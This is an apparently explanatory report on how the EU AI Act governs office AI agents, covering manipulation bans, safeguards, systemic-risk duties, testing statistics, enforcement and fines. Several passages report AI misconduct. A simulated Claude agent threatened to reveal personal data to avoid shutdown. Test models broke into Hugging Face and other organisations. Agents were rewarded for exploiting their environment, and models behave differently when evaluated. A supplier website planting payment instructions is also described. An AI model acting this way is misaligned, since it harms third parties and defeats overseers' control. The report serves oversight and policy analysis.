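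These bans affect agents that can create or edit pictures, video or sound, though they have little to do with persuasion. A provider breaks them if producing such material is the system's intended purpose. A provider also breaks them if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly get it to produce such material without significant technical modification. An office agent that retouches photographs of flats could meet the second test if it would also edit a photograph on request to make a tenant appear naked. The recitals list possible safeguards, including training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse.

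The new bans are clearer about responsibility than the older ones. A deployer breaks them only by using a system in order to produce the prohibited material, so producing it by accident isn't a breach. Article 5(1)(a) has no equivalent rule, and a property manager whose agent manipulates a plumber without being told to can't rely on innocent intentions alone as a defence.

### Evidence from experiments

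Conversational AI can change people's minds, but the main experiments measure opinions, not the significant harm that Article 5 requires. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate online against a human or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age and political leaning. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time, excluding cases where the two were equally persuasive.

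*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found that using personal facts about people did little to make models more persuasive. In the study, 76,977 people in the United Kingdom talked to 19 models about 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more so. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

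That last result matters most for agents, because a firm that trains its agent to win negotiations may get one that makes more false claims, even if nobody asked for this. The finding on personal facts is less reassuring than it looks, since knowing someone's age in a political debate is very different from knowing about their debt in a financial negotiation.

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Some accounts claimed false identities, including that of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, the researchers first used another model to infer personal details, such as the recipient's age, gender and politics, from earlier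 posts. In the draft results, the AI comments persuaded people at three to six times the rate of human comments. The comparison is rough because the human comments came from ordinary forum users, not a control group. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and after an outcry the researchers decided not to publish.

The experiment was clearly deceptive, but it probably didn't breach Article 5(1)(a), even in the weeks after the ban took effect. It would be hard to show that people suffered significant harm by changing their minds in a debate they had asked for. The Act also excludes AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The European Commission interprets this exclusion to cover research into deceptive techniques, but insists that researchers follow recognised ethical standards and other applicable law. A company that ran the same accounts to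 sell investments couldn't use the exclusion, and the people it deceived could lose their savings.

In a test of an agent in a sales role, people manipulated the agent instead. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Employees talked it into steep discounts, it sold metal cubes below cost, and the shop lost money. A later version at the Wall Street Journal's office lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Article 5 doesn't protect agents from being manipulated. In the first shop, Claude also told staff it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer, which shows that an agent can mislead people without gaining anything from it. The Commission would probably excuse this sort of incidental falsehood.

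### Haggling with the plumber

Suppose a self-employed plumber quotes Elmhurst Lettings €900 for the boiler repair. The agent has already said that it is an AI and who it acts for.

| What the agent does | Banned by Article 5? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Offers €700 and says, truthfully, that it is waiting for two more quotes | No | The information is accurate and the plumber can refuse |
| Says Elmhurst can't pay more than €700, when its limit is €900 | Almost certainly not | The statement is false, but only part of the plumber's profit is at stake |
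| Invents a rival offer of €550, which the plumber then matches | Probably not | Deception changes the decision, but one cheap job is rarely significant harm |
| Invents a contract for forty more repairs, so that the plumber charges €400 and borrows €6,000 for parts | Probably, under Article 5(1)(a) | The lie makes a serious financial loss likely |
| Learns that the plumber is deep in debt, and makes the same false promise because of it | Probably, under Article 5(1)(b) | The agent exploits the plumber's economic situation |
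| Falsely says a colleague tested the flue yesterday, so that the plumber skips the test and charges less | Probably, under Article 5(1)(a) | Exhaust gas could poison the tenants |

The invented rival offer is a plain lie that costs the plumber €350, but Article 5 probably doesn't prohibit it, though national contract or fraud law may. Article 5 could apply if the agent had information showing that the plumber would be working at a loss and couldn't afford to, because whether harm is significant depends on the circumstances.

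Hard bargaining alone is not manipulation. An agent negotiating with a plumber can refuse to change its offer, walk away, or point out that the plumber's price is well above average, if that is true. It can also mention that it is contacting other plumbers while it waits for an answer.

Responsibility for the invented contract depends partly on whether the manager or the agent came up with it. If the manager told the agent to promise forty repairs, the manager has used the system in a prohibited way and is not excused by the firm's terms forbidding such use. The firm should not be held responsible if it had built in effective safeguards against foreseeable misuse. If the agent invented the contract by itself, the firm may be responsible. The European Commission expects providers not to market systems that are reasonably likely to behave in prohibited ways, and it divides responsibility according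 to who is best placed to prevent the harm.

### Safeguards for the office agent

The Act doesn't list the safeguards that Article 5 requires. The European Commission expects providers to take "effective and verifiable" measures that are feasible and proportionate, to exclude prohibited uses in their terms, and to explain what human oversight is needed. Four measures follow fairly directly from how the bans work.

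#### Limits on tactics

The firm can forbid the agent from inventing offers, deadlines or promises of future work, and it can check for some of these with ordinary code. Before a message goes out, the gateway that adds the AI notice could compare any rival quote in the message with the quotes on file. If the message cites a €550 quote that isn't on file, the gateway would block it.

This is probably the most useful of the four measures, because most of the prohibited steps in the table depend on a false statement. It works less well for vague claims such as "prices are falling", which code can't easily check. The firm should also avoid rewarding the agent only for low prices. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends spam because its goal is to get as many e-mail replies as possible.

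#### Age and vulnerability checks

A companion or sales agent open to the public needs some way to recognise children, because the Commission considers many risks unacceptable for children even if adults may accept them. Age checks are hardly necessary for an agent that only contacts tradespeople, such as plumbers.

Checks for other vulnerabilities can backfire, because a manipulative agent could use a list of customers in debt to target them. The agent can more safely react to signs of trouble during the conversation, without building a profile. If a tenant mentions unpaid bills or seems confused, the agent can stop negotiating, explain the options neutrally and offer to involve a member of staff. The firm should keep that information away from the part of the agent that sets prices. Knowing someone's age or financial situation isn't itself exploitation, and the Commission accepts that banks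 may lawfully use both to protect vulnerable customers.

#### Confirmation before costly commitments

The agent could require a separate confirmation before anyone takes on a large or irreversible cost. For the plumber, this might apply to any order that involves buying more than €1,000 of parts in advance. The confirmation should come from Elmhurst's order system, not the agent, and list only what Elmhurst has agreed to. If it repeated the agent's claims, a plumber who believed a false promise would confirm it. A confirmation that reads "one repair, €400, no further work agreed" would let the plumber see that the promise is false before spending any money.

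Confirmations lose their value if there are too many. Syed and colleagues list approval fatigue, in which people approve requests without really considering them, among the weaknesses of systems that rely on human oversight. The firm should therefore reserve confirmations for decisions that could cause harm, and give people time to answer, since a night's delay hinders an honest agent very little.

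#### Monitoring whole conversations

A filter that screens one message at a time would let through everything the insurance agent wrote to the widower. The firm needs a check that covers all contact with one person, across e-mail, phone and chat. A second model could look for growing pressure, changing stories or repeated approaches after a refusal, and send doubtful cases to a human. Syed and colleagues point out that agents work between human checkpoints, so manipulation may continue through many steps before anyone notices.

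Testing before release can't replace this. The European Commission gives the example of a system that behaves well when it recognises that it is being evaluated and resumes its undesired behaviour afterwards.

The drawback is privacy, since the firm or the manager has to keep and analyse conversations with people who never chose to deal with the agent. The Commission also warns that a provider's checks for misuse shouldn't become general monitoring of its customers. The firm could run the check inside Elmhurst's own account, delete routine conversations soon afterwards and see only flagged cases. For a boiler repair, that might mean keeping the plumber's messages until the bill is paid and any dispute is over.

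## Managing large-scale risks from the underlying model

This monitoring shows the software firm only what its own agent is doing, but a flaw in the underlying model may affect every firm's agents that run on it. The AI Act leaves risks on that scale mainly to the company that made the model, but requires the company to look for and reduce them only if its model poses "systemic risk".

### When a model poses systemic risk

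Article 3(65) defines systemic risk narrowly. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and able to spread at scale along the supply chain. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or could harm health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

The European Commission's *Article 51*, a page with the current legal text, gives two ways for a model to enter this class. One is to have "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Engineers often estimate this figure with a simple formula:

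C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D the number of tokens the model processes in training. A model with 100 billion parameters would cross the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The threshold is a hundred times the 10²³ operations that the Commission treats as one sign that a model is general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

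A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. The provider can then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

The other way is a decision by the Commission, which can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. The panel can issue an alert by simple majority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission then applies the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data, and number of business and private users. Point (e) covers what the model can do, including its autonomy and the tools it can access.

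Point (e) matters for agents because the computing threshold measures only the computation used in training. A smaller model that can browse the web, run programs and keep working for hours may do more damage than a larger one. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), an early set of answers to common questions, states that a model below the threshold may pose systemic risk because of its scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps.

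The phrase "tools it has access to" is awkward because the builder often connects the tools. If the software firm gives a modest model a bank account and a phone line, it would be odd to designate the model on that basis. The phrase makes more sense if it refers to tools that the model company supplies or has trained the model to use.

### The four duties in Article 55

Article 55, which Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces, gives the provider of such a model four further duties:

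1. **Evaluation.** It must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
2. **Risk mitigation.** It must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use.
3. **Incident reporting.** It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay".
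4. **Cybersecurity.** It must protect the model and the computers it runs on, since a thief could run a stolen copy without any safeguards.

The Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) provides the details. This chapter is relevant only to the few companies with duties under Article 55.

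Signing the code of practice is voluntary. The Commission's list of signatories, as quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is the notable holdout among leading Western companies, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). Meta still has the same legal duties for any model with systemic risk, but must show in some other way that it meets them.

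Article 55 lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but it reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards. A provider that signs the code is therefore in a good position with the AI Office, though the office could still find that the provider has broken the law. Gardhouse and colleagues go further than Article 55 and write that following the code creates a presumption of conformity.

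### The risks every signatory must assess

Each signatory draws up its own list of systemic risks, based on what its model can do and how people are likely to use it. It must also always assess four risks that the code specifies:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks and accidents;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

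An Anthropic experiment described by Gardhouse and colleagues shows what loss of control might look like in an office. The company gave its model Claude a broad goal and access to the e-mails of a simulated business. When Claude read that the managers planned to shut it down, it threatened to reveal unrelated personal information unless they cancelled the plan. Because the business was simulated, the experiment doesn't show how often a real office agent would make such a threat. But the threat depended on what Claude had read and the goal it was pursuing, so testing a model one question at a time isn't enough.

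The code's concept of harmful manipulation is broader than the ban in Article 5 because the provider has to consider what its model could enable before anyone has suffered harm. It is also narrower, because it concerns large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. An agent that cheats one plumber isn't a systemic risk, but a model that has learned to make convincing false promises and powers agents in every EU country might be. The code doesn't require each victim's loss to be significant, so in principle it could cover small losses that Article 5 misses, though €40 from each of 5,000 tradespeople would be far too little to qualify.

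ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that signatories follow this process for each major decision, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run. They combine tests with scenarios of how harm might occur, estimates of its likelihood and severity, and information from earlier incidents. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. If it isn't, they must restrict the model or hold it back until they have added safeguards and repeated the assessment. Outside evaluators play an important part, which provides some check on a company judging its own product.

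### The passages on agents

In its answer on agents, the European Commission names the parts of the code of practice that cover a model's autonomy and its use in agents. The table shows how they apply to the boiler repair.

| Part of the code | Subject | In the boiler repair |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 1.3.1, point 5 | Ability to operate autonomously | The agent finds and hires a plumber after one instruction |
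| Appendix 1.3.1, point 7 | Long-term planning and strategy | It delays its answer to one plumber while it waits for a cheaper quote |
| Appendix 1.3.3, point 1 | Access to tools, computing power and physical systems | It uses e-mail, a phone line and a bank account |
| Appendix 1.3.3, point 4 | Level of human oversight | The manager approves only the final payment |
| Appendix 1.3.3, point 12 | Interaction with other AI systems | It negotiates with a plumbing company's booking agent |
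| Appendix 3.2, second paragraph | Tests that match the model's expected use | The model company tests the model with a mailbox and a browser |
| Measure 5.1, point 7 | Techniques for safe ecosystems of agents | The booking agent can identify the office agent and report suspicious orders |

Appendices 1.3.1 and 1.3.3 list possible sources of risk for the provider to consider. Measure 5.1 requires appropriate safeguards, but point 7 is only an example of them. That point includes ways to identify models and special communication protocols. A signatory can therefore comply without helping agents recognise one another.

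Appendix 3.2 is the most demanding. Its main requirement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), is that testers bring out what a model can really do and guard against the model deceiving them. They can do this by giving the model more computing time, better tools or extra training. The tests must match the abilities of likely wrongdoers and the setting in which people will use the model. A company that sells its model to makers of office agents can't meet this requirement by testing the model only as a chatbot.

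### Who in the company owns the risk

Commitment 8 of the code requires the model company to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how to interpret them.

The code suggests who might hold each responsibility for systemic risk. A committee of the board could oversee how the company handles it. The executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product, could be responsible for managing it. A chief risk officer with no role in building or selling models could support and monitor those executives, and an internal auditor could check that the arrangement works. All of them need enough staff, money, information and computing power.

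Giving ownership of the risk to the head of product is better than giving it to a separate safety team, even though the head of product wants to release the model. If a safety team owned the risk, product managers could treat it as somebody else's problem, and the safety team might lack the authority to stop a launch. But ownership by the head of product works only if the risk officer and the board are willing to overrule a successful colleague.

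### Reporting serious incidents

The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. It doesn't mention hacking. If an agent hacks into another company's computers and reads files without damaging anything, it is unclear whether the company that provides the model must report it.

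The code is clearer about reporting deadlines. Signatories should send a first report within two days if their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, within ten days for a death, and within 15 days for the other kinds of serious harm. They should then report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

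Companies and regulators may disagree about which breaches are serious. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The article adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be to require a report.

### What the agent builder still has to do

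A software firm that only uses the model or modifies it slightly has no duties under Article 55, so it doesn't have to assess systemic risks or hire outside evaluators. The documentation it gets from the model company doesn't include the full risk assessment.

The firm still decides what the agent can do. Suppose a supplier's website contains hidden instructions to send €3,000 to a stranger. The model company may have tested how easily such instructions mislead its model, and trained the model to resist them. But only the firm can decide whether the agent may pay a new recipient without approval, and that decision could matter more than any training. The firm should also run its own tests with the agent's actual tools, and repeat them whenever the model company releases an update.

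If something goes wrong, the Act doesn't require the firm to report it, because the Act's reporting duty for AI systems covers only high-risk ones. The code asks signatories to make it easy for builders and users to report incidents, either to the signatories or to the authorities. The firm should report this way, since it may be the first to notice a flaw that affects other firms' agents too. But it has little incentive to report if doing so would embarrass it in front of customers.

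### Risks that appear only after release

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that a model company can't finish managing some risks before release, because those risks depend on the builder's tools and setting. If they are right, the duties in Article 55 fall on a company that can't see many of the risks it is supposed to reduce. How serious this problem is depends on where the risk comes from.

The code covers tools fairly well. The model company can't test every maintenance database that a builder might connect, but most agents use a few common tools, such as browsers, e-mail and payment services. Appendix 3.2 requires tests with the kinds of tools that the company plans for its model or knows builders use with similar models. A very unusual combination of tools could still cause surprises, which builders have to test for themselves.

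The effects of large-scale use are harder to test in advance, because a fault that occurs once in a million tasks may never appear in a laboratory. The code therefore also requires monitoring after release. A company that runs the model on its own servers can see if thousands of agents start to fail in the same way, and it can change or withdraw the model. It can't change or withdraw copies that people have downloaded, so there is good reason to expect a company to be more cautious before it publishes a model's weights.

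The objection is strongest when harm comes from many agents together. Suppose that in a cold snap 3,000 office agents each ask eight plumbers for a quote. Every agent behaves politely, but together they send 24,000 requests, and an elderly tenant who phones a plumber for help can't get through. If the agents run on models from four companies, each company sees only part of the problem. The code mentions collusion and failed coordination between AI systems as sources of risk, but a company can hardly test its model alongside rival models it has never seen.

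This kind of harm may not be a systemic risk under the Act, because systemic risks have to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and any cheap model can send 24,000 e-mails. The AI Office is better placed than any one company to notice such patterns, because it can ask all of them for information. The Office may still be working out its approach. In *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* (2026), the European Commission lists agents as one of two possible topics for the forum's advice.

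### The first enforcement test

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google made a similar disclosure in September about its Gemini model and three companies.

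OpenAI's investigation found that staff had noticed early signs in late May and did not stop the test after another alert in June, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. The second finding may matter more for Article 55 because it links part of the danger to how the company developed its models.

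The Commission confirmed its first formal requests for information on 29 August. They went to more than 30 providers, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

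*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later followed up with both companies, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor. The newsletter summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups warn that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and call on the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

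Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month, though the decision might slip to January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

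### Whether the research exemption covers these tests

The companies' best defence is that the Act doesn't apply to research and testing before release. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market from the definition of a general-purpose model, and that Article 2(8) puts such activities outside the Act's scope. Huxiu adds that the Act defines a provider as someone who puts a model on the market, so an unreleased model arguably has no provider who owes the duties.

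Barry Scannell, a partner at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). He thinks that lawmakers never imagined agents escaping from tests, and that treating an escaped agent as one a company has put into service is a stretch.

An unnamed Commission official took the opposing view, telling Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing but can act once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official believes this happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

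The comparison is weak as a reading of the Act, though it explains why the public might want a rule. A company puts a model on the market by supplying it commercially, and a model that escapes hasn't been supplied to anyone. The exception that keeps tests in real-world conditions within the Act's scope doesn't support the comparison much either. The Act defines these as deliberate tests of an AI system outside a laboratory or simulation, which excludes an accidental escape.

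The Commission has a better argument, because OpenAI and Anthropic already sell advanced models. Article 55 requires providers to reduce risks that come from a model's development as well as from its use. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission as soon as it knows a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen during training. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models also treat everything a provider develops from one large initial training run as the same model, so a test version may legally be part of a model already on sale. Stanciuc reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

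This argument depends on which model was involved. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that companies may not have to report future ones. Constantin notes that the reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in that incident. If a company loses control of an entirely new model before release, or of a model it never intends to sell, the text of the exemption favours the company.

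That result is hard to defend, because an unreleased model may be more capable than anything on sale and have fewer safeguards. Dropping the exemption altogether would go too far, since it would regulate every small firm's experiments. Lawmakers could instead apply Article 55 from the start of training to any model that its developer expects to cross the computing threshold. Until they do, it is safer for the Commission to demand information about such tests than to impose fines for them.

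## Testing, record-keeping and enforcement

The software firm and Elmhurst Lettings may also have to answer an authority's questions, for example after a plumber complains that nobody disclosed that the caller was a machine. By then the call may be months old and the agent may run on a newer model, so each company's answer will depend on the records it kept.

### What to keep on file

The Act requires few documents for an agent that isn't high-risk. Article 50 doesn't mention test reports or logs, but the firm must still be able to convince an authority that its agent identifies itself and marks its output.

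| Record | Who keeps it | What it shows | Does the Act require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification reasoning | Provider | The agent's purpose, and why it isn't high-risk | Only if the provider relies on the exception for minor tasks |
| Channel map | Both | Every route by which the agent reaches people, and what adds the notice | No |
| Disclosure and marking tests | Provider | What the recipient received, on which channel and from which version | Not expressly, unless the agent is high-risk |
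| Logs | Both | What the agent sent, when and with which notice | Only for high-risk systems, for at least six months |
| Approval records | Deployer | Who checked a published text, and which version | No, but they help to prove that a text needs no label |
| Change reviews | Both | Whether a new tool, model or use affects the category or the notices | Not expressly, unless the agent is high-risk |
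| Staff training | Both | What staff learned about using AI | The Act requires measures to support AI literacy, but no particular record |

If a system relies on the exception for minor tasks, national authorities can ask to see the provider's written assessment. The AI Omnibus, in the text on EUR-Lex, still requires the provider to register such a system, but the entry no longer includes a summary of the provider's reasoning. The provider's own file is now the main record of that reasoning. If the agent's purpose includes no listed use, a page of reasoning is prudent but not required. The provider should attach dated copies of its website and sales videos, because the agent's classification may depend on the claims in them.

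The channel map's entry for plumbers' contact forms might record that a clerk usually reads them, that the gateway puts the notice in the free-text box, and that the agent e-mails instead if the notice doesn't fit. Elmhurst needs its own short map because it might connect a mailbox the firm doesn't know about.

To make its logs less intrusive, Elmhurst can delete a plumber's messages once the bill is paid and keep only the time, channel, agent version, wording of the notice and a hash of each message. If the plumber later produces the original e-mail, the hash can confirm whether it is the one the agent sent.

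A review should follow whenever someone adds a tool, channel or language, updates the model or starts using the agent for a new kind of task. From 2 December 2027, certain deployers of high-risk systems must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using them. Uuk reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. Elmhurst might need to do one if it has an agent check whether tenants can afford the rent, because the duty covers assessments of creditworthiness.

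### How many tests are enough

Suppose the firm sends 300 test messages and finds the notice on every one. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the agent omits the notice with probability p each time, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At 95% confidence, the firm can rule out any failure rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

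If all 300 tests pass, they support a failure rate below about 1%. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean tests. If one of the 300 tests fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%. The firm should then fix the fault and run a new set of tests instead of dropping the bad result from the count.

An agent may contact 50 people in a busy week. Even if each contact has only a 1% chance of failure, independent of the others, the chance that at least one person gets no notice is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

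| Clean tests | Highest failure rate they leave open | Chance of at least one miss in 50 contacts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

Neither the Act nor the Transparency Guidelines set an acceptable failure rate. The European Commission wants everyone who deals with the agent to be "effectively and consistently informed", so a provider that knows its agent fails to give notice in 1% of contacts would struggle to argue that it complies. If 1,000 customers each have an agent that makes 50 contacts, that rate means about 500 people don't get a notice.

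These figures support adding the notice with ordinary code, because few firms can run 3,000 test calls in every language each time the model changes. The gateway checks every real message before sending it, so a fault delays an e-mail instead of letting it reach a plumber without the notice.

Code also needs a different kind of test, because in a given situation it normally either always works or always fails. Testing 300 e-mails from one template therefore reveals little more than testing one. The firm learns more from 30 different situations, such as a plain-text reply, a form with a character limit, a voicemail greeting or a message in Polish. The firm should save large samples for tasks that depend on the model's judgement, such as detecting that a plumber has mistaken it for a person.

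### When failures come together

The calculation assumes that each test is independent and resembles real use. Suppose the 300 tests are 30 conversations with ten messages each. If a model that has taken on a human persona keeps it until the end of the conversation, ten messages provide little more evidence than one. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

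Here n is the number of messages, m is the number in each conversation, and ρ measures how closely results within a conversation agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If ρ is 0.5, the 300 messages count as about 55, which is enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below about 5%, but not below 1%. If ρ is 1, they count as only 30. Testers can't estimate ρ from a run without failures, so the safest approach is to count conversations rather than messages.

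An overall figure can also hide a high failure rate in one channel. If 290 of the tests were e-mails and ten were contact forms, the failure rate on forms could be as high as 26% even though all ten forms passed.

When failures in use are not independent, they can be concentrated among a few customers. Suppose one customer in a hundred has a setting that strips every notice. The average failure rate is still 1%, but 99 customers never miss a notice and the other misses all 50, so the 39% figure is wrong for every customer. The firm could pass thousands of tests on its default settings without finding the fault, so it should also test the settings that customers use.

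Testing a marking system requires measuring both the share of marked texts that the detector misses and the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. A detector that flags none of 300 human-written letters in a test could still wrongly flag almost 1% of such letters in general use.

### Who can investigate

National market surveillance authorities supervise most agents. They can act on their own initiative or after a complaint, and can demand documents, order corrections and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. They can obtain source code only for high-risk systems, and only if the documentation isn't enough.

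The AI Office supervises an agent when the same company makes both the agent and its model. The AI Omnibus extended this rule in Article 75(1) to companies in the same group, so a model company can't bring its agent under national supervision by selling it through a subsidiary. The AI Office also supervises AI systems built into the very large platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. ChatGPT is now one of these search engines, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

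| Who supplies Elmhurst's agent | Disclosure and marking | Elmhurst's labelling |
|---|---|---|
| The model company or its subsidiary | AI Office | National authority |
| The software firm, using a bought model | National authority | National authority |
| Elmhurst itself, using open-source parts | National authority | National authority |

National authorities remain responsible for some AI systems even when one company makes both the model and the system. These include systems in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and some that banks, police and border authorities provide.

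For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can inspect business premises in the EU, order a company to keep data, and make a company's promises legally binding. If a national authority suspects an infringement by one of these companies, it can ask the AI Office to look into it. The AI Office must say within four months whether it will act and, if not, why.

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to the market surveillance authority, even if they aren't a customer and haven't lost money. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act doesn't promise an investigation or compensation. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the Commission has opened an online complaint tool for matters under the AI Office's exclusive supervision, a channel for firms that build on general-purpose models, and another for whistleblowers.

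The plumber may not know where to complain, because the notice names Elmhurst, not the company that made the agent or its model. Elmhurst could help by giving the provider's name to anyone who asks.

National authorities may also interpret Article 50 differently, and CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* warns of contradictory interpretations. That total includes bodies that will rarely deal with office agents, such as a Greek recycling agency, so the risk for Article 50 is smaller than one might expect from the total. Spain's draft law, for example, puts a single agency in charge of Article 50. If one country restricts an agent and another country's authority objects, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified.

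### What signing the Transparency Code changes

Signing the Transparency Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets the marking and labelling duties. Under paragraph 147 of the Transparency Guidelines, authorities will focus on whether signatories have carried out the code's measures. They may also treat those measures as a reason to reduce a fine. A signatory that opts out of part of the code loses these advantages for that part. The advantages apply only if the Commission has assessed the code as adequate.

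The code doesn't cover the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, so a firm that has signed it must prove separately that its agent identifies itself as an AI to people such as plumbers. The recitals of the AI Omnibus confirm that signing also doesn't create a presumption that the firm complies with the law.

A company that hasn't signed must explain how its own measures meet the law. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares those measures with the code's, and warns that such companies may receive more requests for information and access. For the software firm, part of this analysis might look like this:

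| Measure in the code | What the firm does | Gap and response |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata and a watermark in PDF letters | Adds only metadata | No watermark; turn it on in the model's settings |
| A watermark in chat replies of 200 tokens or more | Uses a model that adds one | None; keep the test results |
| Efforts to preserve existing metadata | Loses it when the agent shrinks photographs | Replace the image tool and test again |
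| Detectors that work together by 2 February 2027 | Relies on the model company's detector | Ask the model company for its plans |

A gap between a company's measures and the voluntary code isn't automatically an infringement, because the company may use another method that works equally well. But a company that refuses to sign the code still has to study it and justify every departure from it, so authorities end up measuring everyone against the code. For a small firm that buys its marking from a signatory, signing may be less work than writing this gap analysis. A firm with an unusual product may reasonably prefer to explain its own method.

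### The fines

The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. The AI Omnibus extended the lower limit to "small mid-caps", which are companies that have outgrown the definition of small or medium-sized but have fewer than 750 staff.

Breaches of the bans in Article 5 carry a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% under Article 99(3). Small and medium-sized companies again get the lower figure, but small mid-caps don't. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that providers of general-purpose models face fines of up to €15 million or 3% for breaches of their separate duties. For these providers, the higher figure applies whatever their size.

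| Company and turnover | Article 50 | Article 5 | Duties for models, if it makes one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm, €4 million | €120,000 | €280,000 | €15 million |
| Small mid-cap, €120 million | €3.6 million | €35 million | €15 million |
| Larger company, €300 million | €15 million | €35 million | €15 million |
| Large model company, €20 billion | €600 million | €1.4 billion | €600 million |

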